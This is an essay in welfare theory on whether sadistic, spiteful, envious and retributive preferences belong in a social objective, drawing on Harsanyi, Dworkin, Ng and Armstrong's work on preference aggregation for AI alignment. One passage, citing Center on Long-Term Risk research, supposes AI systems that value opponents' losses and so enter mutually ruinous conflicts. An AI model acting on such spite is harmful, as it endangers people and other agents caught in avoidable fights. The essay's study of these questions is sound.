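# Anti-altruistic preferences and the wish to punish: what a social objective should count

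## Adding up preferences when some people want others to suffer

An anti-altruistic preference is a wish, held for its own sake, that someone else be worse off. Sadism and spite are the clearest examples. Philosophers and economists encounter such preferences when they try to combine individual preferences into a social objective, which is a ranking of outcomes that a society, a planner or a machine is to act on. If every preference is included, the pleasure cruel people take in cruelty counts in its favour. Excluding all wishes for others to suffer may also exclude some that many regard as legitimate, above all the wish to see wrongdoers punished.

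This subject belongs to ethics and welfare theory, but it has also come up in artificial intelligence research, because one common plan for giving AI systems acceptable goals is to have them act on human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists anti-social preferences among that plan's known difficulties, along with the problem of combining many people's preferences at all.

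### Utilities and their sum

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Economists use gambles to make the numbers show how much better. The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. Set the banana's utility at 1 and the coconut's at 0. Then find the lowest chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that the person would accept in place of a guaranteed strawberry. If that chance is 50 percent, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5. If it is 10 percent, the strawberry has a utility of 0.1, and the person evidently thinks it little better than a coconut.

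On a scale built this way, the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, the average utility of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between a strawberry at 0.5 and an apple at 0.3 has a utility of 0.4.

The method can also measure preferences about what happens to other people. Someone can compare gambles over whether a sister recovers from an illness or a rival goes bankrupt, and the answers yield utilities in the same way. Anti-altruistic preferences therefore enter the calculation when a utility function represents everything a person wants, because that includes what they want to happen to others.

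The choice of endpoints is arbitrary, so one person's 0.5 has no fixed relation to another's. A planner who wants to add the two must first decide how much a unit on each scale is to count. For two people, Ann and Bob, the social objective then takes this form:

Ann's weight × Ann's utility + Bob's weight × Bob's utility

Part of the reason to add preferences, rather than multiply them or look only at whoever is worst off, is the Pareto principle. It requires the social objective to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers the first. The version that matters here covers gambles as well as outcomes that are certain. It also covers ties, so if two gambles are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

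In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each individual's preferences and the social ranking obey the rules of expected utility, and the social ranking respects the Pareto principle, then the social ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who wants to combine preferences differently has to give up one of those premises.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why social value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and there are two possible coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. If we set the social value of two coconuts at zero, half the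 value of both getting their fruit must equal half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. Doubling both sides shows that the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the other two values. By a similar argument, each of those two values is the person's utility multiplied by a weight.

Theorists still disagree about whether the sum should add up preferences or welfare. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, reports the economist Amartya Sen's 1976 objection that utilities derived from gambles do not measure welfare in the sense needed to compare it. They measure what people want, which may differ from how well their lives go. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk interpret the theorem in terms of what is good for each person, whereas Harsanyi spoke of preferences. The difference is large for wishes about other people. Suppose someone wants a distant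 criminal to suffer and never learns whether it happened. If the inputs are preferences, the criminal's suffering adds to the total because it satisfies a wish. If the inputs are welfare, it is hard to see what the suffering adds, since nothing has changed in the life of the person who wished for it (unless getting what one wants is good for a person who never finds out). If an onlooker watches and enjoys the suffering, the enjoyment looks like a gain on either reading.

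### The prisoner and the onlookers

Suppose that guards can hurt a prisoner in front of 100 people who would like to see it. The pain costs the prisoner 50 units of utility, and each onlooker gains 1. All weights are equal. The guards act in secret, so no one outside the room takes fright, and no would-be criminal takes warning. The sum is then:

−50 + (100 × 1) = +50

The plain sum implies that the guards should go ahead. Excluding the onlookers' wish leaves only the prisoner's loss, for a total of −50, which implies that they should not go ahead.

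Giving the onlookers' preferences less weight, rather than excluding them, only raises the number of onlookers needed to outweigh the prisoner's loss. At equal weights it takes 51 onlookers, and at a tenth of the weight it takes 501. For any weight above zero, a large enough crowd would outweigh the loss, since the loss is fixed and the number of people who might enjoy it has no obvious limit.

A contributor to the online discussion *Jews and Nazis a version of dust specks vs torture* calls this the "1000 Sadists problem" and describes it as a classic difficulty for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total good. In one version from that discussion, apparently a homework exercise, a society of sadists plans to torture a randomly chosen passer-by as entertainment at its convention, but a member who is taking a philosophy course insists on asking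 a moral philosopher first.

Excluding the wish gives the answer most people want about the prisoner, but in Harsanyi's framework it can conflict with the Pareto principle when malice is mutual. Suppose two neighbours detest each other, and a storm would break a window in each house. Each would lose 1 from their own broken window and gain 2 from the other's. Both would be better off by 1 and so prefer the storm, which means the Pareto principle ranks it above calm weather. Without the spite, the storm scores −2 and ranks below calm weather. A planner who excludes the spite therefore overrules a unanimous preference. This conflict doesn't arise in the prisoner case, because the prisoner objects.

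So far the wishes have been ones that few people would defend. Wishes about punishment are harder.

### An assault and four people who want it punished

A man assaults someone in the street, and there is no doubt about who did it. Four people want the offender punished.

The first is a neighbour who walks the same street and wants the offender punished only to prevent future assaults. If the offender could never attack again and no other potential attacker would ever hear of the sentence, the neighbour would have no reason to want the punishment.

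The victim may want the offense dealt with partly for safety, but would want a response even if the street were perfectly safe from now on. The victim sees that response as something the offender owes them personally for this particular injury.

A stranger who lives far away and has never met either party reads about the case in a newspaper. The stranger thinks that wrongdoers must suffer for what they do. Learning that the sentence will deter nobody, or that the victim has forgiven the offender, does not change this view. The man's guilt does matter to the stranger.

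The last of the four, a sadist, enjoys the thought of the offender in pain and would enjoy it just as much if the police had caught the wrong man.

All four give the same answer when asked to choose between "the offender is punished" and "the offender goes free", so a planner who records only that answer can't tell their preferences apart. To distinguish them, the planner has to ask about other situations, such as one where punishment deters nobody or one where the man is innocent. Researchers who think about conflict between AI systems draw some of the same distinctions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists as an open question how to avoid reinforcing vengefulness or retributivism in AI systems while leaving them capable of deterrence, which amounts to keeping the neighbour's motive without the stranger's.

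Of these four wishes, hardly anyone would leave the neighbour's out of the social objective, and few would defend including the sadist's. People disagree about the victim's and the stranger's. It would be a mistake to equate the stranger's wish with the sadist's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*, the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment has had a dominant role in theories of punishment over the past few decades, although philosophers still dispute what desert is and what value, if any, the suffering has.

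The number of strangers is a further reason to pay particular attention to their wish to punish. An assault has one victim or a handful. More neighbours stand to gain from a safer street, but their number is limited. Millions of strangers can follow a notorious case. If each of them adds even a small amount in favour of a harsher sentence, their total can outweigh the sentence's effect on the offender, just as the onlookers' total outweighed the prisoner's pain. A planner who counts the strangers' wish needs some reason why their total will not become this large.

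### Armstrong's proposal

In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda on how an AI system might combine one person's scattered and often contradictory preferences into a single utility function. Combining different people's functions was officially outside its scope, but section 4.3 mentions some ways of doing it. Armstrong wrote that one could weight the utilities on some semi-plausible scale and add them, but that he had also suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences first. He said there were strong game-theoretical reasons for removing them.

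Malice has to be removed when people's preferences are combined, because Armstrong's method for constructing each person's utility function leaves it in place. The method corrects a person's factual mistakes but not their character. If the neighbour wants a long sentence only because of a false belief that long sentences deter, the method keeps the wish for safety and drops the wish for the long sentence. A cruel person's utility function will still be cruel, which Armstrong accepts because the function is supposed to represent what that person wants faithfully.

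In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from September 2019, Armstrong called anti-altruistic preferences the main theoretical issue in combining people's utilities. The other big issue was which beings to include. Selfish preferences did not worry him, since they amount to ordinary competition for resources. Altruistic preferences need some care, because a plain sum can penalise the people who hold them. If Ann cares only about Bob's happiness and Bob cares only about his own, both utility functions favour Bob and neither favours Ann. Armstrong proposed moving Ann's altruism into the shared objective and giving extra weight to whatever she wants for herself.

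He had no equally neat remedy for anti-altruistic preferences, and said it was "not quite clear where the edge is". Part of the fun of winning a game is that someone else loses, and someone who didn't enjoy that at all might be a very different person. He thought one might tone such preferences down, so that it is fine to want an opponent to lose to one's brilliant chess strategy but not to want someone lowered slowly into boiling acid.

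The earlier suggestion is in a short post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, which Armstrong had written by March 2019. He started from the weighted sum and worried that, because many preferences concern how other people live, simply adding them may give a majority too much power. He considered deleting every preference about other people, but that would also delete the wish that others have basic human rights, along with most preferences about social and cultural systems. A milder option was to delete only preferences for the suffering of others. Armstrong thought this might be a desirable compromise, perhaps one that people would reach by negotiation, but he admitted that the line would be tricky to draw, because wanting higher status for oneself is hard to separate from wanting lower status for everyone else. He did not present the rule as derived from people's own preferences.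 In a comment under a companion post, *A theory of human values*, he said he was "ok with some extra assumptions" about how to combine individuals.

He discussed punishment only in a single parenthesis in the earlier post. He noted that the milder rule would still allow punishment as deterrence or as retribution to a victim, but not as abstract justice. In the assault example, the rule would count the preferences of the neighbour and the victim, but not those of the stranger or the sadist.

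Armstrong gave no argument for dividing them there, and the division is not obvious. The neighbour's wish is easy to classify, because the neighbour wants safety and would accept any means of getting it. But the victim, as described above, wants the offender to answer for the assault whether or not anyone becomes safer. If answering for it has to hurt, the victim's wish looks much like a preference for another person's suffering. Either having been wronged changes what kind of wish it is, or the wish is anti-altruistic too and Armstrong's rule makes an exception for it. If it is an exception, Armstrong would need a reason not to make another for the stranger.

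## What makes a preference anti-altruistic

Whether the victim's wish is anti-altruistic depends on what it means to want someone else to be worse off for its own sake. Economists have a simple notation for how much one person cares about another, which helps show where people disagree about punishment.

### A weight on other people's welfare

Suppose that Ann's utility depends on her own welfare and on Bob's:

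Ann's utility = Ann's welfare + (a × Bob's welfare)

The number a is the weight that Ann gives to Bob's welfare. With more people, person i's utility is i's own welfare plus the sum of every other person j's welfare, each multiplied by a weight a_ij. These weights are part of a person's preferences and are separate from the weights that a planner gives to Ann's and Bob's utilities when adding them up.

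If a is zero, Ann doesn't care about Bob's welfare. If it is 0.5, she would give up to half a unit of her own welfare to bring him one unit, and if it is −0.5, she would give up the same amount to take a unit away from him. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of such models, calls a constant positive weight altruism and a constant negative weight spite.

Even a tiny negative weight can do a lot of harm. In the prisoner example, a weight of −0.02 for each of the 100 onlookers was enough to outweigh the prisoner's pain.

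Ann's weight on Bob is negative if she would like Bob's welfare to fall while everyone else's stayed the same. The neighbour in the assault case wants only safety, so would not like such a fall in the offender's welfare. The neighbour's weight on the offender is therefore zero or positive, even though the neighbour votes for punishment.

Enjoyment of others' suffering is harder to classify. *Distribution*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, separates pure altruism from the "warm glow" that some people get from doing good without caring about the person they help. A cruel person could similarly care only about the thrill of hurting someone, and be just as happy to get it from a pill that hurts nobody. This person wants suffering only as a means to pleasure, so if the pleasure counts as part of their own welfare, they place zero weight on the victim's.

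A definition of anti-altruism is not much use if it doesn't cover the people who most enjoy others' suffering. The simplest fix is to leave out of "own welfare" any pleasure or distress that people get from how others are faring, and to count it in the weight they give to others' welfare instead. Economists mostly avoid the problem because their experiments use money in place of welfare.

### Weights that depend on what the other person has done

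A fixed weight does not describe people well. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects an offer of $3 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of $7. If a weight on the proposer's payoff is all that explains this choice, it must be −3/7 or lower.

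Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, examined the last of ten rounds of this game in experiments from four countries. Responders rejected 35 percent of demands of roughly $7 or more. To explain that rate with fixed weights, Levine had to give the large middle group of players a weight of −3/7. But a proposer with that weight would do better to demand $7 than $6, since the expected utilities, allowing for the risk of rejection, are 3.71 and 3.43. About half of the proposers nevertheless demanded around $6. A fixed attitude toward the other player therefore can't explain both the frequent rejections and the moderate demands.

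Levine therefore let the weight depend on what the other player is like. Each player has a coefficient for general goodwill or ill will, and the weight is an average of the two players' coefficients:

Weight on the other player = (own coefficient + λ × other player's coefficient) ÷ (1 + λ)

The number λ measures how much the other player's character matters. Levine settled on a λ of 0.45, with 28 percent of players having a coefficient of 0.29, 52 percent a coefficient of −0.22 and 20 percent a coefficient of −0.9. When two players from the most generous group meet, each gives the other a weight of 0.29. The weight falls to about −0.08 when one of them knowingly meets someone from the most spiteful group, so even the most generous players would give up a little of their own payoff to make the most spiteful ones worse off.

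The estimates put 72 percent of players below zero. This may overstate how common anti-altruistic preferences are, because some of those players may have only disliked getting the smaller share.

In an earlier model, people respond to how someone intends to treat them. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gives each player a kindness score. It compares what the player chooses to give the other with an equitable amount, which is halfway between the most and the least that the other could get from an efficient choice (one that wastes nothing). Giving less than the equitable amount makes the score negative. A player's utility is then:

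Own material payoff + the other's kindness to me × (1 + my kindness to the other)

If I believe the other player is being unkind, the first score is negative, and I can raise my utility by being unkind in return. If the other player could not have affected my payoff, the score is zero and I have nothing to reciprocate.

Kindness scores in this formula never fall below −1, so the bracket never falls below zero. Revenge can therefore at most cancel the bitterness of having been treated badly, and it never leaves the avenger better off than the material payoff alone would. Sadism has no such limit, and a sadist gains from another person's pain even without having been injured.

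Rabin's model covers only two people, each reacting to how the other treats them, so it suits the victim of the assault much better than the stranger, whom the offender never touched. Levine's model comes closer to the stranger, who could take the assault as evidence of a bad character. But someone who believes in punishing wrongdoers usually wants punishment for what a person has done. A man with a vicious character who has never acted on it deserves no sentence. The stranger's weight might therefore look like this, with made-up numbers:

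- 0.1 on anyone who has done nothing seriously wrong
- −0.1 on anyone who has

A planner who wants to filter out anti-altruistic preferences has to decide whether such a conditional weight counts. If the planner removes every weight that could turn negative, this excludes both the stranger's and the victim's wish to punish, and part of nearly everyone's preferences if Levine is even roughly right. If the planner removes only weights that are negative towards everybody, retribution still counts, but so does racial hatred, because a racist's weight is also conditional and turns negative when the other person belongs to a group the racist hates.

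So if retribution is acceptable, it cannot be merely because the weight is conditional. The planner would have to look at the condition itself, and could point out that people are responsible for committing an assault but not for their ancestry.

Aristotle drew a similar division in the *Rhetoric*. He defined anger as an impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight to oneself or one's friends, which makes it a response to a particular person. Hatred can extend to whole classes, and his examples were thieves and informers. Hatred of a class may therefore start from what its members do, but unlike a victim's anger, it needs no particular injury. Time can cure anger but not hatred, and an angry man may come to pity the person who offended him. The angry man wants the offender to feel the pain, while the hater wants harm done and does not mind whether anyone feels it.

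### Spite and sadism

Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, define spite broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Because the motivation need only arise under some conditions, the definition covers vengefulness and retributivism, meaning an intrinsic wish to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. It also covers ill will towards particular groups and a general wish to thwart everyone, which the three think is rare in humans. It leaves out punishment that an agent chooses for its results. Of the four people in the assault case, only the neighbour clearly falls outside the definition.

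The definition is this wide because Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry about destructive conflicts between AI systems. An agent that values its opponent's losses will be less averse to a mutually ruinous fight, whether or not the opponent deserves them. That is a good reason to group these motives together when predicting conflict, but it doesn't settle whether a planner should ignore all of them when people hold them.

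Sadism is similarly defined as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for someone to suffer. It differs from spite, which is a preference for someone's wishes to fail. Suffering and failed wishes usually occur together, since people want not to suffer and are upset when their plans fail. But suppose Ann secretly ruins the novel that Bob hoped people would read after his death, and Bob dies happy. This would satisfy a spiteful preference but not a sadistic one.

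The two also differ when an offender asks to go to prison out of remorse. Someone who only wants to thwart him should refuse, while someone who wants him to suffer should agree, as should most people who want him to get what he deserves. Retributivism therefore fits a little awkwardly under a definition of spite based on frustrated preferences, because a retributivist may be content to give a guilty man the punishment he wants.

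On this broad definition, the stranger would count as a sadist even if the thought of the offender in pain gave the stranger no pleasure. In the everyday sense, a sadist enjoys suffering, whoever the sufferer is. This narrower meaning works better here because it distinguishes the sadist from the stranger.

Such people exist outside philosophers' examples. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* reports two studies led by the psychologist Erin Buckels, in which people who scored high on a measure of sadism seemed to enjoy hurting others and put in extra effort to do it.

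Economists have also found costly harm without provocation, though its motive is harder to identify. In one game, two players each start with $10 and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. A player who cares only about the two payoffs would do this only if they gave the other's payoff a weight below −0.2. According to Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, Sebastian Prediger and colleagues found that about 40 percent of herders from poor grazing land in southern Namibia destroyed a partner's money, compared with about 23 percent from better land. The essay attributes this to spite, envy or malice, but also links it to scarcity and competition. Some of the apparent malice may be rivalry if the herders were used to seeing a neighbour's gain as their own loss.

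### Envy, rivalry and dislike of inequality

Envy is about something the other person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes an "envious preference" as preferring that neither person have the good than that only the rival have it. If Ann envies Bob's job in this sense, she would like him to lose it even if she could never get it herself.

Philosophers disagree about whether envy can be benign, meaning free of any wish for the rival to lose. Protasi, in *Varieties of Envy*, distinguishes emulative, inert, aggressive and spiteful envy. Emulative enviers care about the good, believe they can get it, and try to raise themselves instead of bringing the rival down. Sceptics reply that this is ambition or longing rather than envy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that real envy tends to go away when the rival loses the good, which would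 be strange if the envier had only wanted to have it too. A planner can distinguish wanting a job like Bob's from wanting Bob to lose his without settling what to call these feelings, because only the second puts negative weight on Bob.

Rivalry for something scarce is easy to confuse with envy. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick tried to define envy, spite, competitiveness and related attitudes by how you rank four outcomes: you and another person both have a good, only the other person has it, only you have it, or neither of you does. Edward objects in *On the definition of jealousy and other emotions* that some goods don't allow all four outcomes, since two boxers can't both win a match and only one person can be the first to climb Everest.

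A boxer who wants to win has to want the opponent not to win, but may wish the opponent well in every other way. This answers part of Armstrong's worry about games, where one player's fun seems to require the other's defeat. A winner who was merely competing wouldn't mind if the loser went home just as happy. Minding would show that the winner puts a negative weight on the loser's happiness.

Some evidence suggests that people keep these attitudes separate. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 73 undergraduates choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points with another player, who could not retaliate within the game. They estimated concern for the other's payoff separately from feelings about being ahead or behind. About 27 percent of participants gave the other's payoff a negative weight, and the same percentage liked to come out ahead, but the two traits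 were unrelated. Someone could want to do better than the other player and still be glad when the other player did well. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and unpaid, but they are far below Levine's 72 percent. This suggests that estimates of ill will depend heavily on which other motives a model includes.

Edward's second objection to Nozick is that a ranking of outcomes does not reveal the reason behind it. He imagines twins, Clarissa and Sabrina. Clarissa wants them both to have a triangle on their foreheads, because she likes triangles and likes looking the same as Sabrina. Her ranking is the one Nozick gives for jealousy, but she isn't jealous.

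Dislike of inequality raises the same problem with more at stake. In a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people lose utility from having less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, from having more. Suppose a player in the ultimatum game counts every dollar of disadvantage as a loss of 50 cents. An offer of $2 leaves the proposer with $8, so the player's utility from accepting is:

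2 − (0.5 × 6) = −1

Rejecting gives zero, so the player rejects, and gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8. A spiteful player might do just the same.

Sobel notes that a person in this model gives negative weight to people who have more than they do and positive weight to people who have less. *Distribution* contrasts this with a status-seeker, who gives negative weight to both.

A dislike of inequality puts a negative weight on the better-off, but few people would exclude it from a social objective for that reason. An extreme egalitarian, who thinks inequality is unjust in itself, can share an envious person's preference, believing it would be better for nobody to have some good than for one person to have it. A planner who removed every negative weight would remove this egalitarian conviction as well as the envy.

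Egalitarians can reply that they want a smaller gap, and that the rich person's loss is only one way to get it, since making the poor better off would satisfy them just as well. This reply is weaker when the poor can't be made better off and the egalitarian would still take from the rich for nobody's benefit. The stranger could make the same defence by claiming to want justice, with the offender's suffering merely the form it takes. That works only if something else, such as a confession or repayment, would do instead. If justice is the suffering itself, nothing else would do, and the stranger wants the offender to suffer.

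### Three questions for the four people

Sobel shows how changing the facts of a case can separate the possible motives for revenge. Paul, an executive with more than ten years at a company, loses his job when business turns bad. He destroys vital documents on his last day, then sabotages the company's computer files for six months until someone catches him.

Paul may have retaliated because he dislikes his boss, Marsha, because he wants to be known as someone it is unwise to cross, or because he is repaying what he sees as an injustice. If he wants the reputation, he needs people to know that he retaliated, and he has less to gain if he is close to retirement. If he is repaying an injustice, his age shouldn't matter, but he should be less inclined to retaliate if Marsha had no choice about firing him.

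We can sort the four people who want the man punished for the assault in the same way, by asking whether each would still want him to suffer if only one fact changed.

| | If it prevented nothing? | If the victim asked for mercy? | If he had done nothing wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | No | Yes, if it still prevented assaults | Only if it still deterred others |
| Victim | Yes | No | No |
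| Stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sadist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column picks out the neighbour, the only one whose wish is purely instrumental. It leaves the victim, the stranger and the sadist together, so a planner who asked only this question would have to treat all three alike. (The victim's "yes" assumes that answering for the assault has to hurt. A victim who would be satisfied with an admission of guilt might say no.)

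The last column picks out the sadist, but a neighbour who cared only about preventing assaults would also have to accept punishing the man if the public wrongly believed he was guilty, because the punishment could still frighten off other attackers. Most real neighbours would say no because they also care about not hurting innocent people, not because they want deterrence.

The victim and the stranger differ only in the middle column. That column's question is an odd one for the victim, who would have to imagine no longer wanting what they want now. Asking about someone else's case is easier. Suppose another person is assaulted and forgives the attacker. If the first victim thinks this attacker may now go free, then the first victim's own wish rests on what offenders owe the people they hurt. If the first victim still wants this attacker to suffer, they hold the stranger's view as well as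 a personal grievance.

Each of the four gives a different set of answers, but other people could give the same answers as the stranger for worse reasons. For example, a bigot might want guilty people punished only when they belong to a group he hates. We would have to change the offender's group and ask again to detect this.

Another person loves to see people in pain but has scruples about the innocent, and so saves the enjoyment for criminals. This person also wants the man to suffer even when it prevents nothing and even when the victim asks for mercy, and loses interest if he turns out to be innocent. Asking whether they would rather the assault had never happened might expose the difference. Someone who cares about justice should say yes without hesitation, while someone who enjoys watching the guilty suffer has a reason to be glad that there are guilty people.

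## Arguments for excluding such preferences and for counting them

Asking about other situations can show a planner what each of the four people wants, but the planner still needs a reason to exclude any of their wishes. Part of the appeal of adding up preferences is that nobody has to decide whose tastes are good. A planner who excludes the sadist's wish merely because it is repellent loses that advantage. Most defenders of exclusion therefore look for a reason in whatever makes adding up preferences attractive.

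### Harsanyi on goodwill

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports the weighted sum, but he did not want to include every preference in it. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the planner first corrects preferences by asking what each person would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This step might change the victim's wish if it came from a moment of rage. The planner then excludes any preference that is still clearly antisocial. Harsanyi's examples are sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

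He starts from the claim that our duties to other people rest on a general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ann gives me some reason to help her get what she wants, but no amount of it could oblige me to help her hurt Bob out of sheer malice. Since no one has a duty to satisfy her malicious preference, it should not count in the social objective. This excludes only the hostile part of Ann's personality from the moral community, and she remains a member.

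A critic can agree that I have no duty to help Ann hurt Bob and still explain it differently. Perhaps goodwill towards Ann gives me a weak reason to help her, while goodwill towards Bob gives me a much stronger reason to refuse, so her malice counts but is outweighed. The two explanations lead to different decisions only when there are many malicious people, as with the prisoner's 100 onlookers. Harsanyi's explanation gives the answer most people want in that case, but the argument was supposed to justify that answer rather than rely on it.

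Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. I don't think ignoring Ann's considered wish violates this principle, because it concerns what is good for Ann, not whether anyone must hurt Bob for her sake.

There is a more serious difficulty in Harsanyi's other route to utilitarianism. He asked what someone would choose who had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their position. Such a chooser would maximise average utility. In the prisoner case, the chooser has one chance in 101 of losing 50 and 100 chances in 101 of gaining 1:

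(−50 + 100) ÷ 101 ≈ +0.5

So the chooser would let the guards go ahead. Impartial choice of this kind does not imply that malice should be excluded, and Harsanyi needs goodwill as an extra premise. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a similar complaint by the philosopher Eric Rakowski and answers that utilitarians can start instead from an observer who has equal concern for everyone. That seems right, but the case for exclusion then depends on why one adds up preferences at all. Someone who sees the sum as a gamble over whose life one might lead has no obvious reason to drop the onlookers' gains.

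Harsanyi did not define precisely which preferences are antisocial. In a note, he credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for the distinction, and left the problem for another occasion. The lack of a criterion matters for the assault case because one would expect a victim to feel resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences.

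Harsanyi later moved to a much broader exclusion. In a note to his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wrote that the social utility function should leave out all "external preferences", including benevolent ones. The term and an argument for the broader rule come from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

### Dworkin on equal treatment

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that the only defensible utilitarianism counts personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, and excludes external preferences, which concern other people's. He gave the example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

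He argued that utilitarianism appeals to people because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If the planner counts external preferences, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much others respect or like them. A black applicant then loses out both to the people competing for the same place and to people with nothing at stake who think he should have less. A policy that wins only because of the second group's preferences does not treat him as an equal.

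Dworkin would also exclude some preferences that involve no cruelty. Suppose a white man is pleased when black people succeed and even more pleased when white people do. Dworkin would exclude his preference because counting it would make people's prospects depend on who likes them.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that equal treatment might require counting such preferences. A man with contempt for black people is also a member of the public, and a planner who ignores much of what he cares about seems to count him for less than someone whose wishes are all about himself. Dworkin had called including external preferences a form of double counting. Chang sides with Hart, arguing that it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make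 it.

The later version of the argument objects to the content of the preferences. A Nazi, for example, might want Aryans to have more of what they want, and Jews less, because of who they are. This preference amounts to a theory of justice, and it contradicts the planner's principle that everyone's preferences count equally. Dworkin held that a planner who accepts this principle cannot stay neutral towards a preference that denies it.

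Chang objects that a planner can, without contradiction, count the wishes of people who believe a moral theory the planner thinks is false. Chang adds that if contradicting utilitarianism were enough for exclusion, the planner would also have to exclude wishes based on John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, yet keep plain favouritism, which rests on no theory and so contradicts nothing. Chang still reaches a conclusion close to Dworkin's, arguing that preferences showing unequal concern for others don't fit a procedure meant to express equal concern. A planner who counts people's moral opinions is also partly conducting a poll, and may sacrifice some people's interests to a popular view that the planner thinks is wrong.

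That last point applies to the stranger, who believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer. A utilitarian planner rejects this belief. If the planner lengthens the sentence because millions of people hold the belief, the offender serves extra time because of an opinion that the planner considers mistaken.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of operation "laundering preferences". His filters exclude certain classes of preference before the planner adds up the rest. Goodin thought the decision procedure itself could justify this without appealing to an outside standard of good taste, because someone who aggregates preferences out of respect for people has already taken on commitments about which ones can count. But Hart and Dworkin start from the same respect for persons and reach opposite conclusions, so the procedure alone doesn't seem to settle much about which preferences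 to count.

Dworkin's rule excludes a lot, because it ignores even a preference about one's own life if that preference depends on an external one. An ascetic may want to consume less so that others can have more, and under this rule the planner would see a benefit in getting the ascetic to consume more. The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs because she enjoys pleasing an audience and would not do it for the fee alone. They say the rule implies that she should not perform. Chang repairs the rule by counting people's moral convictions about how they want to live themselves and ignoring their convictions about how others should live.

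Dworkin also leaves unclear what he means by a "good". If a person's satisfaction at an offender's punishment counts as a good for that person, every external preference can be redescribed as personal and the filter removes nothing. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have something narrower in mind, perhaps sensory or physical experience.

### Ng on counting the same welfare twice

Double counting has a more exact meaning in the work of the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, takes two people, one of whom cares about the other. Call them Ann, who cares only about herself, and Bob, who puts a weight of 0.5 on Ann's welfare. The planner has two options:

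| | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Option y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher under x, but total utility is higher under y because it counts Ann's welfare once through Ann and again, at half weight, through Bob. Bob's concern for Ann therefore leads a planner who maximises total utility to choose y, even though Bob himself prefers x.

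Malice has the reverse effect. If the weight Bob gave Ann's welfare were −0.5, her welfare would count half as much as his. Adding up welfare alone solves both problems, because each person then has a weight of one whatever Bob's attitude to Ann. This removes altruism from the social objective along with malice, as Dworkin's rule does.

Ng makes an exception for feelings. Suppose that one of two people must die, and that they differ only in that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope that the one with relatives survives. The relatives' grief is a loss in their own lives, so counting it is not double counting. The planner should leave out the concern that remains after counting a person's own feelings.

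Some economists doubt that people want anything for others beyond its effect on their own feelings. Ng answers with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful devil offers you a choice of two buttons. Pressing A makes you slightly happier than pressing B but sends everyone else to hell, while B gives everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice as soon as you have made it, so you will never feel guilt or pride. Most people would press B, which shows that their concern for others goes beyond their own feelings.

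The argument from double counting is convincing only if the planner should be adding up welfare. If the planner is adding up preferences, Bob's wish about Ann enters once, as Bob's, just as his wish for a holiday does. Ng replies, using parents as an example, that the law should make sure children's welfare counts as fully as their parents' but would overcorrect if it made the children's count for more. This is plausible, but someone who wants to respect preferences might say that parents are entitled to want their children's welfare to count for more. Ng ultimately relies on the further claim that only happiness is good in itself.

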